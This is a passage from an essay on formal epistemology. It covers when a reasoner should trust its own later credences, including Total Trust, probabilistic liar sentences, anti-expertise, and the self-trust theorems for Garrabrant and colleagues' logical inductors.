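| Tomorrow, if it is a collie | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | $0.60 |

Trust holds for every claim about the breed, and her credence in each claim lies within the range of values it could take tomorrow. But her estimate of the bet's winnings lies outside the range of estimates she could have tomorrow. Tonight she expects to lose money on the bet, and tomorrow she will want to take it whatever she hears, so she would rather decide now.

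Dorst and colleagues therefore extend Trust from claims to quantities, such as winnings. Their principle, Total Trust, requires that if you suppose your later estimate of a quantity will be at least t, your present estimate given that supposition is also at least t. Her estimates of the bet's winnings violate this, because tomorrow's is certain to be at least 30 cents and today's is lower. They prove that Total Trust is equivalent to preferring, in any decision, to rely on the expert's credences rather than your own. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

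Total Trust doesn't require the martingale property. Suppose a beagle's bark will make the tenant 90% sure the dog is a beagle, but a basset's bark will make her only 80% sure it is a basset. Tonight her credence in a beagle is 0.5, and she expects tomorrow's to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 on average. Either way, tomorrow's credence will be closer to the truth than tonight's, so she has good reason to let her later self decide. Yet Demski's bookmaker can use his ticket and note to make a sure 5 cents from her, because she expects her credence to rise from 0.5 to 0.55.

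Dorst and colleagues reply that this is not one set of bets, because the terms vary with the situation. When she buys back the ticket she sold him the next day, she pays 90 cents if the dog is a beagle and 20 cents if it is a basset, and these are different options. If the terms of each bet have to be the same in every situation, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit only from someone who violates Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues are inclined to think that the variable-price bets don't show irrationality, but they say the question needs more discussion. The question matters for strong self-trust because the price of van Fraassen's third bet also depends on what the customer has come to believe.

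The inequality matters even for people who will know their own credences. Dorst and colleagues show that when all the decisions depend on a single question, such as tomorrow's weather, you may be right to leave them to a forecaster whose credences you wouldn't adopt. This is why the timid tenant lost nothing by leaving decisions about the dog to her later self.

### Whether an ideal agent knows her own credences

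A defender of strong self-trust can object that an ideal agent would have none of these doubts. If the clock viewer knew that her credence in X was 2/3, and was certain that this was the right response to the glance, she could infer that the hand was on 3. Her credence in X would then drop to 0, and the exception would disappear. Elga calls it "desperate" to require certainty about what it is rational to believe after such a glance.

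McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, defends the ideal agent differently. He argues that such an agent makes only random errors, never systematic ones, and that Christensen's and Elga's criticisms therefore fail. A small change to the clock shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the glance gives the tenant a definite reading, which is equally likely to be correct, one position too low or one too high. If the reading is 3, she will again be 2/3 sure that the hand is on 2 or 4, but now the hand will be on 2 or 4 two-thirds of the times she gets this reading. Strong self-trust holds because she is conditionalising on a reading that she knows.

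In the original version, a hand on 3 misleads her in the same way every time. The disagreement is partly about whether people always have a reading they can know for certain. Williamson has argued that they don't, because two appearances can differ too slightly for anyone to tell them apart. If he is right, the random-error clock models a better observer than the one Elga describes.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, gives a different reason for doubting that an ideal agent would be certain of her own credences. Even if her introspection were flawless, she would need evidence that it was, and no evidence is likely to justify complete certainty about that, so being certain would be a fault in her.

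The same-time version of Reflection holds for anyone who knows her own credences exactly, but a very small doubt about them is enough to break it. Christensen imagines psychologists telling him that he probably has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that he is the Messiah, as millions of other people do. He gives their view some weight. But his credence that he is the Messiah, conditional on his having that 1 in 10,000 credence, should still be less than one in a million.

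Christensen keeps a weaker requirement for people who know their own minds fairly well. Suppose he is 80% sure that tomorrow will be sunny, and 90% sure that this is his credence. Suppose also that, conditional on having that credence, he thinks he is too optimistic and the chance of sun is only 60%. By the laws of probability, his credence in sun must then be between 54% and 64%, which contradicts the original 80%. So the more confident and accurate he is about his own credence, the closer he must come to taking it at face value. He doesn't consider this a special duty to respect oneself, since the same reasoning would apply to his wife's credence if it happened to be close to his.

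In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush (2016) argues that a person can be badly wrong about her own credences without being irrational. She follows Frank Ramsey in taking a credence to be a disposition to act. For example, an employer may sincerely deny any racial bias and still choose between otherwise identical applications by the applicants' names. On Ramsey's view, those choices are evidence of what he believes, and other people may recognize the belief before he does.

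A betting argument that Soshichi Uchii published in 1973 seems to prove the opposite. Suppose the tenant's credence that there is a dog upstairs is 0.7, but she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookmaker pays her 80 cents for a ticket that obliges her to pay him $1 if her credence is 0.7. Since it is 0.7, she is bound to lose 20 cents. Roush replies that the loss is certain only because the argument ignores every situation in which her credence is something else. The bookmaker might as well look at a coin that has already landed and then bet with her on it. In both cases she loses because she lacks information about a contingent fact, whether that is how the coin landed or what her credence is. Roush proposes a more general principle connecting people's credences with their beliefs about what those credences are, and argues that it protects them from a sure loss even if they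 are wrong about what they believe.

The same gap in self-knowledge weakens van Fraassen's argument against the tenant who is waiting for the bark. In the third bet, his bookmaker offers to buy back her ticket on the beagle for 90 cents once her credence is 0.9. But if she knows the bookmaker's plan, she can infer from the offer that her credence is 0.9, and therefore that the dog is a beagle. She will then keep the ticket, since it is certain to pay a dollar.

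## Sentences about one's own future belief

The truth of some claims depends on what the tenant thinks, whereas the breed of the dog upstairs does not. Suppose that tonight she writes in her notebook, "At eight tomorrow morning, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5." Call this sentence L. L is true if her credence in it at eight is 0.3, and false if her credence is 0.7.

She can see tonight that strong self-trust will fail for L. If she supposes that her credence at eight will be 0.3, she should be certain of L now, because that credence would make L true, but strong self-trust requires her credence now to be 0.3. Unlike in the earlier cases, the failure doesn't come from a tablet or a forgotten dinner, and she can't prevent it by being more careful tomorrow. L is the main reason that logical inductors, the reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, satisfy only a weaker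 condition.

### Doing without the word "this"

It's tempting to blame the word "this" and to hope that a more careful language would have no such sentences. But any language that can describe computations has them. The proof, which logicians call the diagonal lemma, generalises the trick Gödel used to write a sentence of arithmetic that is true only if it has no proof. It applies to a reasoner whose credences are the output of a program, so that "P_m gives this sentence a credence below 0.5" is a claim about what a program outputs. It goes like this:

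1. Give every text a number, including texts with a blank in them. Computers do this anyway when they store a text as a string of digits.
2. Write a small program, FILL. Given a number k, it finds the text with that number, writes k in the text's blank, and outputs the number of the result.
3. Take the text "P_m gives a credence below 0.5 to the sentence whose number is FILL(__)". Suppose that its number is 4302.
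4. Write 4302 in the blank. The result is L: "P_m gives a credence below 0.5 to the sentence whose number is FILL(4302)".

L is the sentence you get by writing 4302 in the blank of text 4302, and FILL(4302) is its number. So L is true if and only if P_m(L) is below 0.5. L refers to itself through a number and a recipe, without using "this" or a name for itself. Anyone who can follow the recipe, including the reasoner whose credences L describes, can prove the equivalence.

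In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) mention a related method, the recursion theorem, which lets a program work with its own description. The tenant doesn't need the theorem, because the notebook is enough.

### Why no value works

The clash takes two cases to prove. Let y be any value that the agent thinks P_m(L) might take.

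- If y is below 0.5, then L is true on the supposition that P_m(L) = y. So P_n(L given P_m(L) = y) is 1, which is more than y.
- If y is 0.5 or higher, L is false on that supposition. So P_n(L given P_m(L) = y) is 0, which is less than y.

Strong self-trust demands y in both cases, so it fails at every value.

The proviso about probability zero doesn't help. Suppose the tenant's credence in L at eight might be any number from 0 to 1, so that Huttegger's version of the condition applies, with ranges in place of exact values. Given that her credence at eight will be below 0.5, her present credence in L is 1, but the average credence she expects to have is below 0.5. Given that it will be at least 0.5, her present credence in L is 0, but the average is at least 0.5. If she is sure to have some credence in L at eight, at least one of these two ranges has positive probability, and the condition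 fails there.

Threshold trust has the same problem. It requires her credence in L to be at least 0.5 on the supposition that P_m(L) will be at least 0.5, but on that supposition her credence is 0. She could avoid this by being certain that P_m(L) will be below 0.5, but then she must be certain of L now while expecting to doubt it tomorrow. In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter credits Catrin Campbell-Moore with a general argument of this kind from 2016, which applies to every principle that makes people defer to an expert on both sides of a threshold of 0.5.

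Although L is called a "liar sentence", it can be true or false without contradiction, unlike "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction either way. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, reports that Caie makes this point about a similar sentence. Mahtani compares that sentence to what Roy Sorensen called an epistemic blindspot, a consistent claim that a particular person can't truly believe. "The tenant has no beliefs" might be true, and the tenant's sister could truly believe it, but the tenant couldn't. In the same way, the tenant is badly placed to judge L, but her sister could know whether it is true by learning the tenant's credence in it.

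### The average survives

Suppose she thinks her credence in L at eight is equally likely to be 0.499 or 0.501. Her expected credence is 0.5. L is true in the first case and false in the second, so her credence in L tonight is also 0.5, and the martingale property holds exactly. Yet conditional on her credence at eight being 0.499, she is certain of L.

The martingale property would also hold if the two values were 0.2 and 0.8. This would be an extreme version of the case of the tenant who read the barks backwards, since L is true whenever her credence is low and false whenever it is high. Her squared error would be 0.64 whether L is true or false, compared with about 0.25 if she stays near the threshold. A concern for accuracy therefore gives her a reason to move towards 0.5, which the martingale property alone does not.

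The step from the martingale property to strong self-trust assumed that she would know her own credence at the later time. She can't know her credence in L, because if she knew at eight that it was 0.499, she would see that L was true and her credence would no longer be 0.499.

Even a slight tendency to be right about one's own credence in L leads to a contradiction. Schechter describes a 2013 argument by Caie about thinkers who are always more than 50% sure that their credence is on the side of 0.5 where it actually is. If such a thinker's credence in L is at least 0.5, she is more than 50% sure that it is, and so more than 50% sure that L is false, which means her credence in L must be below 0.5. If her credence is below 0.5, she is more than 50% sure that it is, and so more than 50% sure of L. Both cases are contradictory, so no coherent thinker who understands L can have this ability.

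Skyrms's two-ticket proof doesn't establish the equation for L. At a price of 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if L is true and trades at 40 cents at eight would have to be worth four-tenths as much as a ticket that pays a dollar if L trades at 40 cents at eight, whether or not L is true. But anyone who sees L trading at 40 cents at eight knows that L is true, so they know both tickets will pay. They will also want to buy L, which pushes its price up until it reaches 50 cents, when they will want to sell.

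### The brain scanner

Garrabrant and colleagues describe this from the reasoner's point of view, using a threshold of 80%. A friend has a very precise brain scanner that can read your credences. She asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". As ten o'clock approaches, you may become very confident that the claim is true. But then your credence is above 80%, which would make the claim false, so your confidence should fall. If you become fairly confident that the claim is false, your credence is low, which would make it true, so your confidence should rise sharply. Your credence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scan will show.

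Their Paradox Resistance theorem shows that a logical inductor ends up in the same position. A logical inductor revises its credences each day, and no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the nth sentence in an infinite list is true if and only if the inductor's credence in it on day n is below 0.8. The theorem states that this credence converges to 0.8 as n increases. The same holds for any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

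Treating the credences as ticket prices shows why. A ticket on the nth sentence pays $1 if its price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were 70 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a ticket on each of those days, knowing it would pay $1, and make 30 cents each time. If the price were 90 cents on infinitely many days, she could sell tickets that were certain to be worthless. Since no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits, the price can differ from 80 cents by any fixed amount on only finitely many days.

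The definition of a logical inductor allows only trading strategies whose orders change continuously with the price. Without this restriction, the argument would also rule out a price of 79.999 cents, because a trader who knew that the price was below 80 could profit by buying. With it, a trader can't place a large order to buy at just under 80 cents and an equally large order to sell at 80. She has to reduce her purchases gradually as the price rises towards the threshold, and each trader stops buying at some price. The inductor's price settles where the traders' orders no longer push it either way. As far as any efficient trader can tell, that price is 80% likely to be just below the threshold. If it looked more likely than that, traders would buy, and if it looked less likely, they would sell.

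Anyone with enough computing power can later calculate the exact price and find out which side it fell on. The theorem also concerns the list as a whole, so it does not guarantee anything about how a logical inductor treats a particular sentence on a particular day, before the inductor has learned the pattern.

These sentences are about an inductor's credence on the same day. For a sentence like L, which is about a later credence, the inductor's present credence still comes to match its expected later credence, so the martingale property holds approximately. But its credence that both L is true and its later credence in L will be at least 0.5 goes to zero, because the two provably cannot both hold. A logical inductor therefore violates strong self-trust on L, which Garrabrant and colleagues consider the right result.

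### People who are usually wrong

There are more ordinary cases like L. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish learning that one's judgment is unreliable (it doesn't follow the truth very well) from learning that it is anti-reliable (it tends to be wrong). They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably consider herself to be about a subject.

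Christensen retells an example from Egan and Elga. Professor X, a geologist, studies the record of Professor Z and concludes that Z is an anti-expert, someone whose beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. Her conclusion is not odd until she discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say she should then change her opinions so that she is no longer an anti-expert, because her past record is evidence that her present views are wrong.

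Squared error shows why there has to be a limit. If the tenant knows that her credence in a claim is c, she expects an error of c × (1 − c), which is never more than 0.25. When she read the barks backwards, the expected error was 0.52. She can coherently expect an error that large of Professor Z, or of herself tomorrow, but not of a credence she knows she has now.

Egan and Elga assume that rational people are certain what their credences are. Christensen rejects this assumption but keeps what he considers their essential insight, that there is a tension between having coherent credences, being confident and correct about what they are, and thinking poorly of them. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) objects to the claim that it is never rational to consider oneself an anti-expert, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. The two views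 conflict less than they seem to, because real people often don't know exactly what they believe, and a low opinion of one's own judgment can be the first step towards correcting it.

Most anti-experts can correct their credences. If only 20% of the claims that Professor X believes to degree 0.8 are true, she can lower her credence in them to 0.2 and be well calibrated, because changing her credence doesn't change the rocks. But whether L is true depends on the tenant's own credence in it. If she expects that credence to be 0.8 and corrects it to 0.2, she makes L true, so 0.2 is as inaccurate as 0.8 would have been.

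Suppose a learner driver checks her mirrors properly only when she doubts that she will pass her test. She will pass if her credence in passing is below 0.5 that morning, and fail otherwise. The sentence "I will pass" doesn't mention her credences, but if she knows that passing depends on them in this way, the proof for L applies to it word for word.

### Banning the sentences

The simplest response is to forbid P_m from applying to claims about P_m. Alfred Tarski dealt with the ordinary liar paradox this way, using a series of languages in which each can describe the truth of sentences only in the languages below it. Schechter describes a version for credences, in which each credence function in a series gives zero credence to any sentence that mentions that function or a higher one.

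Strong self-trust could then hold for sentences about leases and dogs. But on this view, two provably equivalent sentences can get different credences if only one of them mentions a credence, and a sentence can get zero credence even though someone has proved it. The ban also rules out many harmless opinions, such as the tenant's opinion in the morning about how sure she is of the lease.

The ban would also be hard to enforce. A reasoner that can think about programs can think about the program that produces its own credences without recognising it, and there is no general method for determining whether a given program produces those credences. The ban also doesn't help with the learner driver, whose claim is about a driving test.

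### Accepting incoherent credences

Caie is willing to give up the laws of probability for such cases. Mahtani explains how Caie reaches this view from van Fraassen's argument about calibration. Suppose you have a credence of 1/4 that a certain card is a diamond. A single card can't be one-quarter a diamond, but if you give every card in the pack the same credence, your credence matches the frequency of diamonds. Van Fraassen counts people as irrational if their credences could never match the frequencies, however many similar claims were added, and he derives the laws of probability from this standard.

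Caie applies van Fraassen's standard to Annie, who has some credence in the sentence that her credence in it is not at least 0.5. If she has the same credence in any number of similar sentences, they are all true when that credence is below 0.5 and all false when it is 0.5 or more. Her credence never matches the frequency of truths among them, so by the standard she is irrational to have any credence in the sentence. Caie objects that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. At most, she could be required to come as close to the frequencies as she can, and he says that in some cases the closest credences are incoherent.

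For example, suppose that we measure inaccuracy by squared error and that Annie has a credence of 0.5 in her sentence, which is therefore false. If she is coherent, she also has a credence of 0.5 in its denial, and her squared errors add up to 0.5, the lowest total possible for a coherent pair of credences. If she keeps her credence of 0.5 in the sentence but becomes certain of its denial, the total falls to 0.25. If she then restores coherence by lowering her credence in the sentence to 0, the sentence becomes true and the total rises to 2.

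To have the most accurate credences, then, Annie must keep a credence of 0.5 in a sentence she is certain is false, because otherwise it wouldn't be false. She seems to be choosing her credence for its effect on whether the sentence is true, rather than following her evidence. She will also pay 50 cents for a ticket on the sentence and a dollar for a ticket on its denial, although only one ticket can pay out. Her credences are incoherent, and the derivation of the martingale property, like most of the arguments for trusting one's later self, assumes coherence.

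Mahtani suggests avoiding this by asking whether anybody could have these credences and be calibrated, rather than whether Annie herself could. Caie considers this the best way to save van Fraassen's argument, but replies that it is hard to see why calibration should matter if it isn't something Annie herself should aim for.

Logical inductors suggest another answer to Caie's argument, which assumes that Annie has exactly the same credence in each of the similar sentences. A logical inductor's credences in its list of sentences vary slightly from day to day, with some just below 0.8 and others not. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences in the list keeps returning to values as close to 0.8 as one likes. So the inductor's credences can match the frequency of true sentences without breaking the laws of probability, as long as the credences aren't measured too precisely.

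### Leaving the credence open

Campbell-Moore revises the semantics, the rules that determine when a sentence about probabilities is true. She builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which assigns truth values first to sentences that don't mention truth, then to sentences about those, and so on, but never to the ordinary liar. In her version, some sentences about their own probability get only a range of values instead of a single number. If L is one of them, there is no exact y to put in the equation, as with van Fraassen's vague opinions. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) similarly argues, on different grounds, that a rational agent should suspend judgment on what she calls the Probabilistic Liar.

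As Schechter points out, responses of this kind imply that some apparently meaningful sentences have no rational credence. The tenant might also need an opinion about L, since her friend with the scanner could offer her a bet on it. And if she plans to suspend judgment, she can reason that she will have no credence in L at eight, so she won't have one below 0.5, so L is false. Blocking this inference requires saying that L is then neither true nor false, which means changing the logic as well as the probabilities.

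### Inexact access

The last response gives up exact knowledge of one's own credences. In 2013 Paul Christiano and his co-authors proposed that if an agent's credence in a claim lies strictly between two numbers, the agent should be certain that it does. Suppose that L concerns the agent's present credence in L, and that this credence is 0.4. It lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.5, so the agent is certain that it is below 0.5, and therefore certain of L, which contradicts its credence of 0.4. Every other value except 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction, so the agent's credence in L must be 0.5. The agent is then certain that its credence is within a millionth of 0.5, but not certain whether it is below 0.5.

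Christiano and his co-authors proved that coherent credences of this kind exist, but gave no way to compute them. Logical inductors come close to having such credences, and theirs can be computed. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if an inductor's credence in a sentence lies between two limits, and is at least a small margin away from both, the inductor becomes nearly certain that the credence is between them. If the credence lies outside the limits by at least the same margin, the inductor becomes nearly certain that it is outside. The margin can shrink towards zero over time, but the theorem guarantees nothing for credences within the margin of a limit, which is where the credences in liar sentences end up.

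Christensen had considered something similar for people. Since nobody can be sure of having a credence of exactly 0.8, he suggested restating the same-time version of Reflection with ranges, so that your credence in a claim, supposing that your credence in it is between 0.7 and 0.9, should also be between 0.7 and 0.9. A sentence like L can pass this test for the range from 0.45 to 0.55, but not for the range from 0.5 to 0.55, because L is certainly false if your credence is in that range. Ranges with sharp edges therefore don't solve the problem on their own.

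Schechter shows that even a weak principle of trust leads to a contradiction when credences have exact values. The principle is that you should have zero credence in "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". It follows from the same-time counterpart of strong self-trust, and also from the weaker principles that Elga and Dorst put in its place. Now let A be a sentence that is true if and only if the rational credence in A is 0. The two halves of the quoted claim are then equivalent, so the whole claim is equivalent to A, and the rational credence in A is 0. But that makes A true, and since we have just proved A, the rational credence in it can't be 0. The argument doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. Even if one adopts a logic that tolerates the contradiction, a related sentence that Schechter constructs can be used to prove that it is rational to be certain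 of anything.

Schechter thinks that rejecting his principle may be the best response, but he fears that this would mean giving up the search for any acceptable principle of this kind. That seems too pessimistic if the principle only has to hold approximately. Suppose the rational credence in his sentence is one in a million. The sentence is then false, so this credence is almost perfectly accurate, and it violates his principle by only one part in a million.

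Of the four responses, inexact access seems to me to sacrifice the least. It keeps the laws of probability, allows L into the language and gives it a credence. It does give up exact self-knowledge, but people never had that. It also changes what one can expect from a later opinion. A logical inductor's credence in L is close to 0 conditional on its later credence being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional on its later credence being extremely close to 0.5.

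## How logical induction obtains a weaker condition

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a logical inductor's trust in its own later credences from a single rule about betting, which is less demanding than the one behind the usual Dutch book arguments. In their shorter 2017 paper, they repeat a complaint by the philosopher Ellery Eells that, under the usual rule, a bookmaker can exploit a customer if he knows one logical fact that she doesn't. If he has calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi and she hasn't, he can sell her tickets on the wrong digits at 10 cents each and be sure of a profit. To be safe from him, she would have to know all of mathematics. The new rule requires only that a reasoner be safe from bookmakers with limited computing power, and only from losses that grow without limit.

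### A market in unproved sentences

The reasoner works alongside a slow source of proofs. Each day the source may add finitely many sentences to a list of proved sentences, and it never removes any. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database. Another example is a program that, by day n, has listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

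Every day, the reasoner posts a price for a ticket on each sentence that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The price on day n is the reasoner's credence in the sentence, P_n. The prices must be computable, but the reasoner can otherwise set them by any method. A good reasoner will often price a true sentence near $1 long before its proof reaches the list.

The bookmakers in this setting are traders, who decide each day how many tickets to buy or sell. The time a trader needs to work out her orders on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, and computer scientists usually call such a procedure efficient. Her orders may depend on every price up to and including today's, as long as a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly. For example, she can buy one ticket for every 10 cents the price is below 50 cents and sell one for every 10 cents it is above. She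 then buys one ticket at 40 cents, a tenth of a ticket at 49 cents and none at 50 cents.

Most of the trader's tickets will be on sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet, so her tickets are valued in every scenario that is still open. A scenario makes each sentence true or false, and it stays open as long as it is consistent with the proved sentences and the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if her total gain, across all days and the scenarios open on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

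Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the proof reaches the list on day 10. A trader who buys one ticket a day never risks more than $5. From day 10 on, each of her tickets is worth a dollar in every open scenario, so she gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

She can also profit without learning whether any particular ticket will pay. Suppose she buys ten tickets on one sentence at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the source then proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, her tickets are worth at least $10 in every open scenario, even if nobody ever finds out which sentence is true.

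The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor. A trader may still win a million dollars from a logical inductor, as long as there is a limit to her total winnings. Van Fraassen's argument, by contrast, requires the bookmaker to win only once, even if he wins just 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a program that computes such prices. Traders' orders must change continuously with prices, so they can't jump from buying to selling. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer therefore guarantees that, for any one trader, there are prices at which she wants to trade nothing, except perhaps to buy at a dollar or sell at zero, where she can't gain. The program searches for prices so close to these that she can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, and hence at most a dollar in total. The trader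 it sets prices against combines all the efficient traders, each with a budget, and the program takes more of them into account every day.

### Lists of questions, and a later day for each

The criterion doesn't rule out a wrong price for one sentence on one day, because no trader can make unlimited profits from a single mistake. The theorems therefore concern infinite sequences of sentences, with the nth sentence considered on day n. For example, let X_n be the claim that the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7, so that on day 6 the inductor considers the millionth digit. There must be an efficient way to write out the sentences, but not necessarily to decide whether they are true. This sequence qualifies because 10^n is written as a 1 followed by n zeros, though calculating the digit takes far longer. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the inductor's credence P_n(X_n) approaches 0.1 as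 n grows.

The theorems use the sign ≈ for this kind of approach. If x_n ≈ y_n, the gap between the two numbers shrinks to zero as n grows, and it exceeds any given positive margin on only finitely many days. A gap of 1/n, for instance, is 0.1 on day 10 and 0.001 on day 1,000. If x_n ≳ y_n, then x_n may exceed y_n by any amount, but any shortfall has to shrink to zero. Neither sign gives a date by which the gap or shortfall will be small.

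Each question also needs a later day on which the inductor returns to it. A deferral function f gives the later day, f(n), for the nth question. For example, f(n) could be n + 1 (the next day), 2n, or 10^n. It must be later than n, and calculating it must take no more steps than some fixed power of f(n), so that when the day comes there has been time to work out that it is the right day. Below, m is short for f(n), so P_m is again the later credence.

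If f(n) is 10^n, the inductor returns to the thousandth digit of pi on day 1,000. By then an efficient trader has had time to calculate the digit, so for large n the later credence P_m(X_n) is very close to 1 or 0.

The tenant couldn't have calculated her future credence, because it depended on dogs and heating pipes. An inductor's prices, by contrast, are the output of a program, so P_m(X_n) is fixed in advance, like a digit of pi. On day n, the inductor is uncertain about it only because running the program up to day m would take too long. It can therefore have credences about its later credences, just as it can about any other long calculation.

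### Expected Future Expectations

The first of the four theorems covers quantities as well as claims. Let V_n be any quantity between 0 and 1 that a formula defines exactly, such as the proportion of 7s among the first 10^n digits of pi. The market sells only tickets on sentences, so the inductor's expected value for V_n has to come from their prices. On day n, one takes the average price of n tickets:

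E_n(V_n) = [P_n(V_n > 0) + P_n(V_n > 1/n) + … + P_n(V_n > (n − 1)/n)] / n.

Suppose that on day 10 the inductor is certain that the quantity is 0.35. The tickets for "more than 0", "more than 0.1", "more than 0.2" and "more than 0.3" cost a dollar each, and the other six cost nothing. The average price is 0.4, which is off by 0.05. On day n this rounding error is at most 1/n, so it disappears over time. Garrabrant and colleagues use this average instead of the more obvious method, which is to multiply each possible value by its probability and add the results, because that sum could exceed 1 if the inductor hadn't yet worked out that V_n has only one value.

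Their theorem, Expected Future Expectations, is

E_n(V_n) ≈ E_n(E_m(V_n)).

In the long run, the expected value that the inductor assigns to the nth quantity today matches the expected value it expects to assign on day m. It doesn't keep estimating these quantities as low while predicting that its later estimates will be high.

The proof starts on the later day, m. E_m(V_n) is the inductor's expectation of V_n on that day, and the error in a logical inductor's estimates of its own current expectations shrinks to zero. So on day m, the inductor has nearly the same expectation for V_n as for "the value of E_m(V_n)". Garrabrant and colleagues had already proved this for the nth quantity on day n. To apply it here, they rearrange the list so that V_n is in place f(n), and fill the empty places with zeros. Writing out the new list efficiently requires checking whether each day's place holds one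 of the original quantities or a zero, so f must be easy enough to calculate.

The second step carries the result back from day m to day n, using a theorem called Preemptive Learning. Roughly, if the inductor's estimate of the nth item on a list will always rise to a certain level on day n or later, then in the long run it is already at about that level or higher on day n. Likewise, if the estimate will always fall to a certain level, it is already at about that level or lower.

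Let the nth item be the difference V_n − E_m(V_n). On day m, the inductor's estimate of this difference is close to zero. Its estimate on day n can't keep being clearly negative or clearly positive, because it will always move to about zero by day m. So the estimate on day n must approach zero, and so must the difference between the two sides of the theorem.

### The trader who sells on day f(n)

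Preemptive Learning is plausible because a trader could otherwise profit by buying on day n and selling on day f(n). In the simplest case, she notices that the nth ticket costs 50 cents on day n and always about 70 cents on day f(n), so she buys it and later sells it for a profit of about 20 cents.

She usually can't predict the later price, but she can make trades whose profit barely depends on it. Suppose that on infinitely many days, a ticket worth V_n dollars costs 5 cents less than a ticket worth E_m(V_n) dollars. She buys the first and sells the second. On day m the two tickets have nearly the same price, whatever it is, so she reverses both trades and keeps about 5 cents. Demski's bookmaker used the same pair when he sold the tenant a ticket on her lease and bought a note for the value of her later credence.

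Her possible losses can build up between the two days. If f(n) is 10^n and she finds a 5-cent gap every day, she doesn't close her day 3 trade until day 1,000. By then she has opened nearly a thousand others that are still running, and in some open scenario she could lose up to a dollar on each. If her possible losses keep growing, she doesn't count as exploiting the market, even though every trade will eventually make money.

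Garrabrant and colleagues prove a lemma that deals with this. In its proof, a trader adds up her stakes in all the trades that don't yet guarantee a profit, and makes each new trade small enough to keep the total within a dollar. Once a trade guarantees a profit, she can use its stake for new ones. Each trade returns at least a fixed fraction of its size, so her profits grow without limit while her possible losses stay bounded. A market that kept offering her such trades would violate the criterion. Her orders must also change continuously with the price, so she phases them in, perhaps starting at a gap of 4 cents and reaching a full ticket at 5.

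The proofs of the four self-trust theorems rely on Preemptive Learning rather than on this trader. But Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a closely related trader to explain why an inductor's credence in any given sentence eventually settles. If the credence kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy at the lower one and sell at the higher one forever.

### No Expected Net Update

The second theorem applies the first to claims. If V_n is the truth value of X_n, then each ticket in the average amounts to a ticket on X_n. The inductor's expected value for V_n therefore approaches its credence in X_n, and the first theorem becomes

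P_n(X_n) ≈ E_n(P_m(X_n)).

This is the martingale property, except that the equality is approximate. For the digits of pi, with f(n) = 10^n, the later credence will be close to 1 if the digit is a 7 and close to 0 otherwise. The inductor assigns a probability of about 0.1 to the digit being a 7, so its expected later credence is about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as its current credence.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the inductor knows, for example, that on day m it will have credence 0.7 in X_n, for every n, then P_n(X_n) approaches 0.7 as well. The tenant was in this position when her friend told her how sure of the lease she would be by morning. She had only one report to respond to, though, while the inductor has an endless list from which to learn the pattern.

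An appendix also gives a separate proof of the second theorem, by the same route as the first. On day m, the inductor's estimate of its own credence in X_n is almost exact, so it gives nearly the same price to a ticket on X_n and to a ticket worth P_m(X_n) dollars. Preemptive Learning then implies that the two prices are already nearly equal on day n.

### The same under conditions

The martingale property didn't rule out the tenant who mistook the heating pipes for a dog. The third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, rules out lasting mistakes of this kind in a logical inductor. It is

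E_n(V_n × w_m) ≈ E_n(E_m(V_n) × w_m).

Here w_m is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the prices up to day m. The rule for calculating it must be efficient to write down, and the weight must change continuously with the prices, as a trader's orders do. The weight works like the terms of a called-off bet. The bet stands if the weight is 1, is void if it is 0, and stands for 30% of the stake if it is 0.3.

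The tenant whose later credence depends on the pipes would fail this test. Suppose the weight rises steadily from 0, when her later credence is 0.2, to 1, when it is 0.8. The left side is the expected value of the weight times the truth value of "there is a dog". The weight is 1 half the time, and there is a dog in half of those cases, so the left side is 0.25. The right side is the expected value of the weight times her later credence, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

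The proof again starts on day m, when the weight is an ordinary number that the inductor can calculate from its prices. On that day, the inductor's expectations for V_n and for "the value of E_m(V_n)" are nearly equal, and they stay nearly equal when both are multiplied by the same number. By then the inductor also treats "V_n multiplied by the weight" as V_n multiplied by that number, so its expectations for the two weighted quantities are nearly equal on day m. Preemptive Learning carries this near-equality back to day n. The trader's version changes just as little. She scales both of her tickets by the weight, and on day m they still have nearly the same price.

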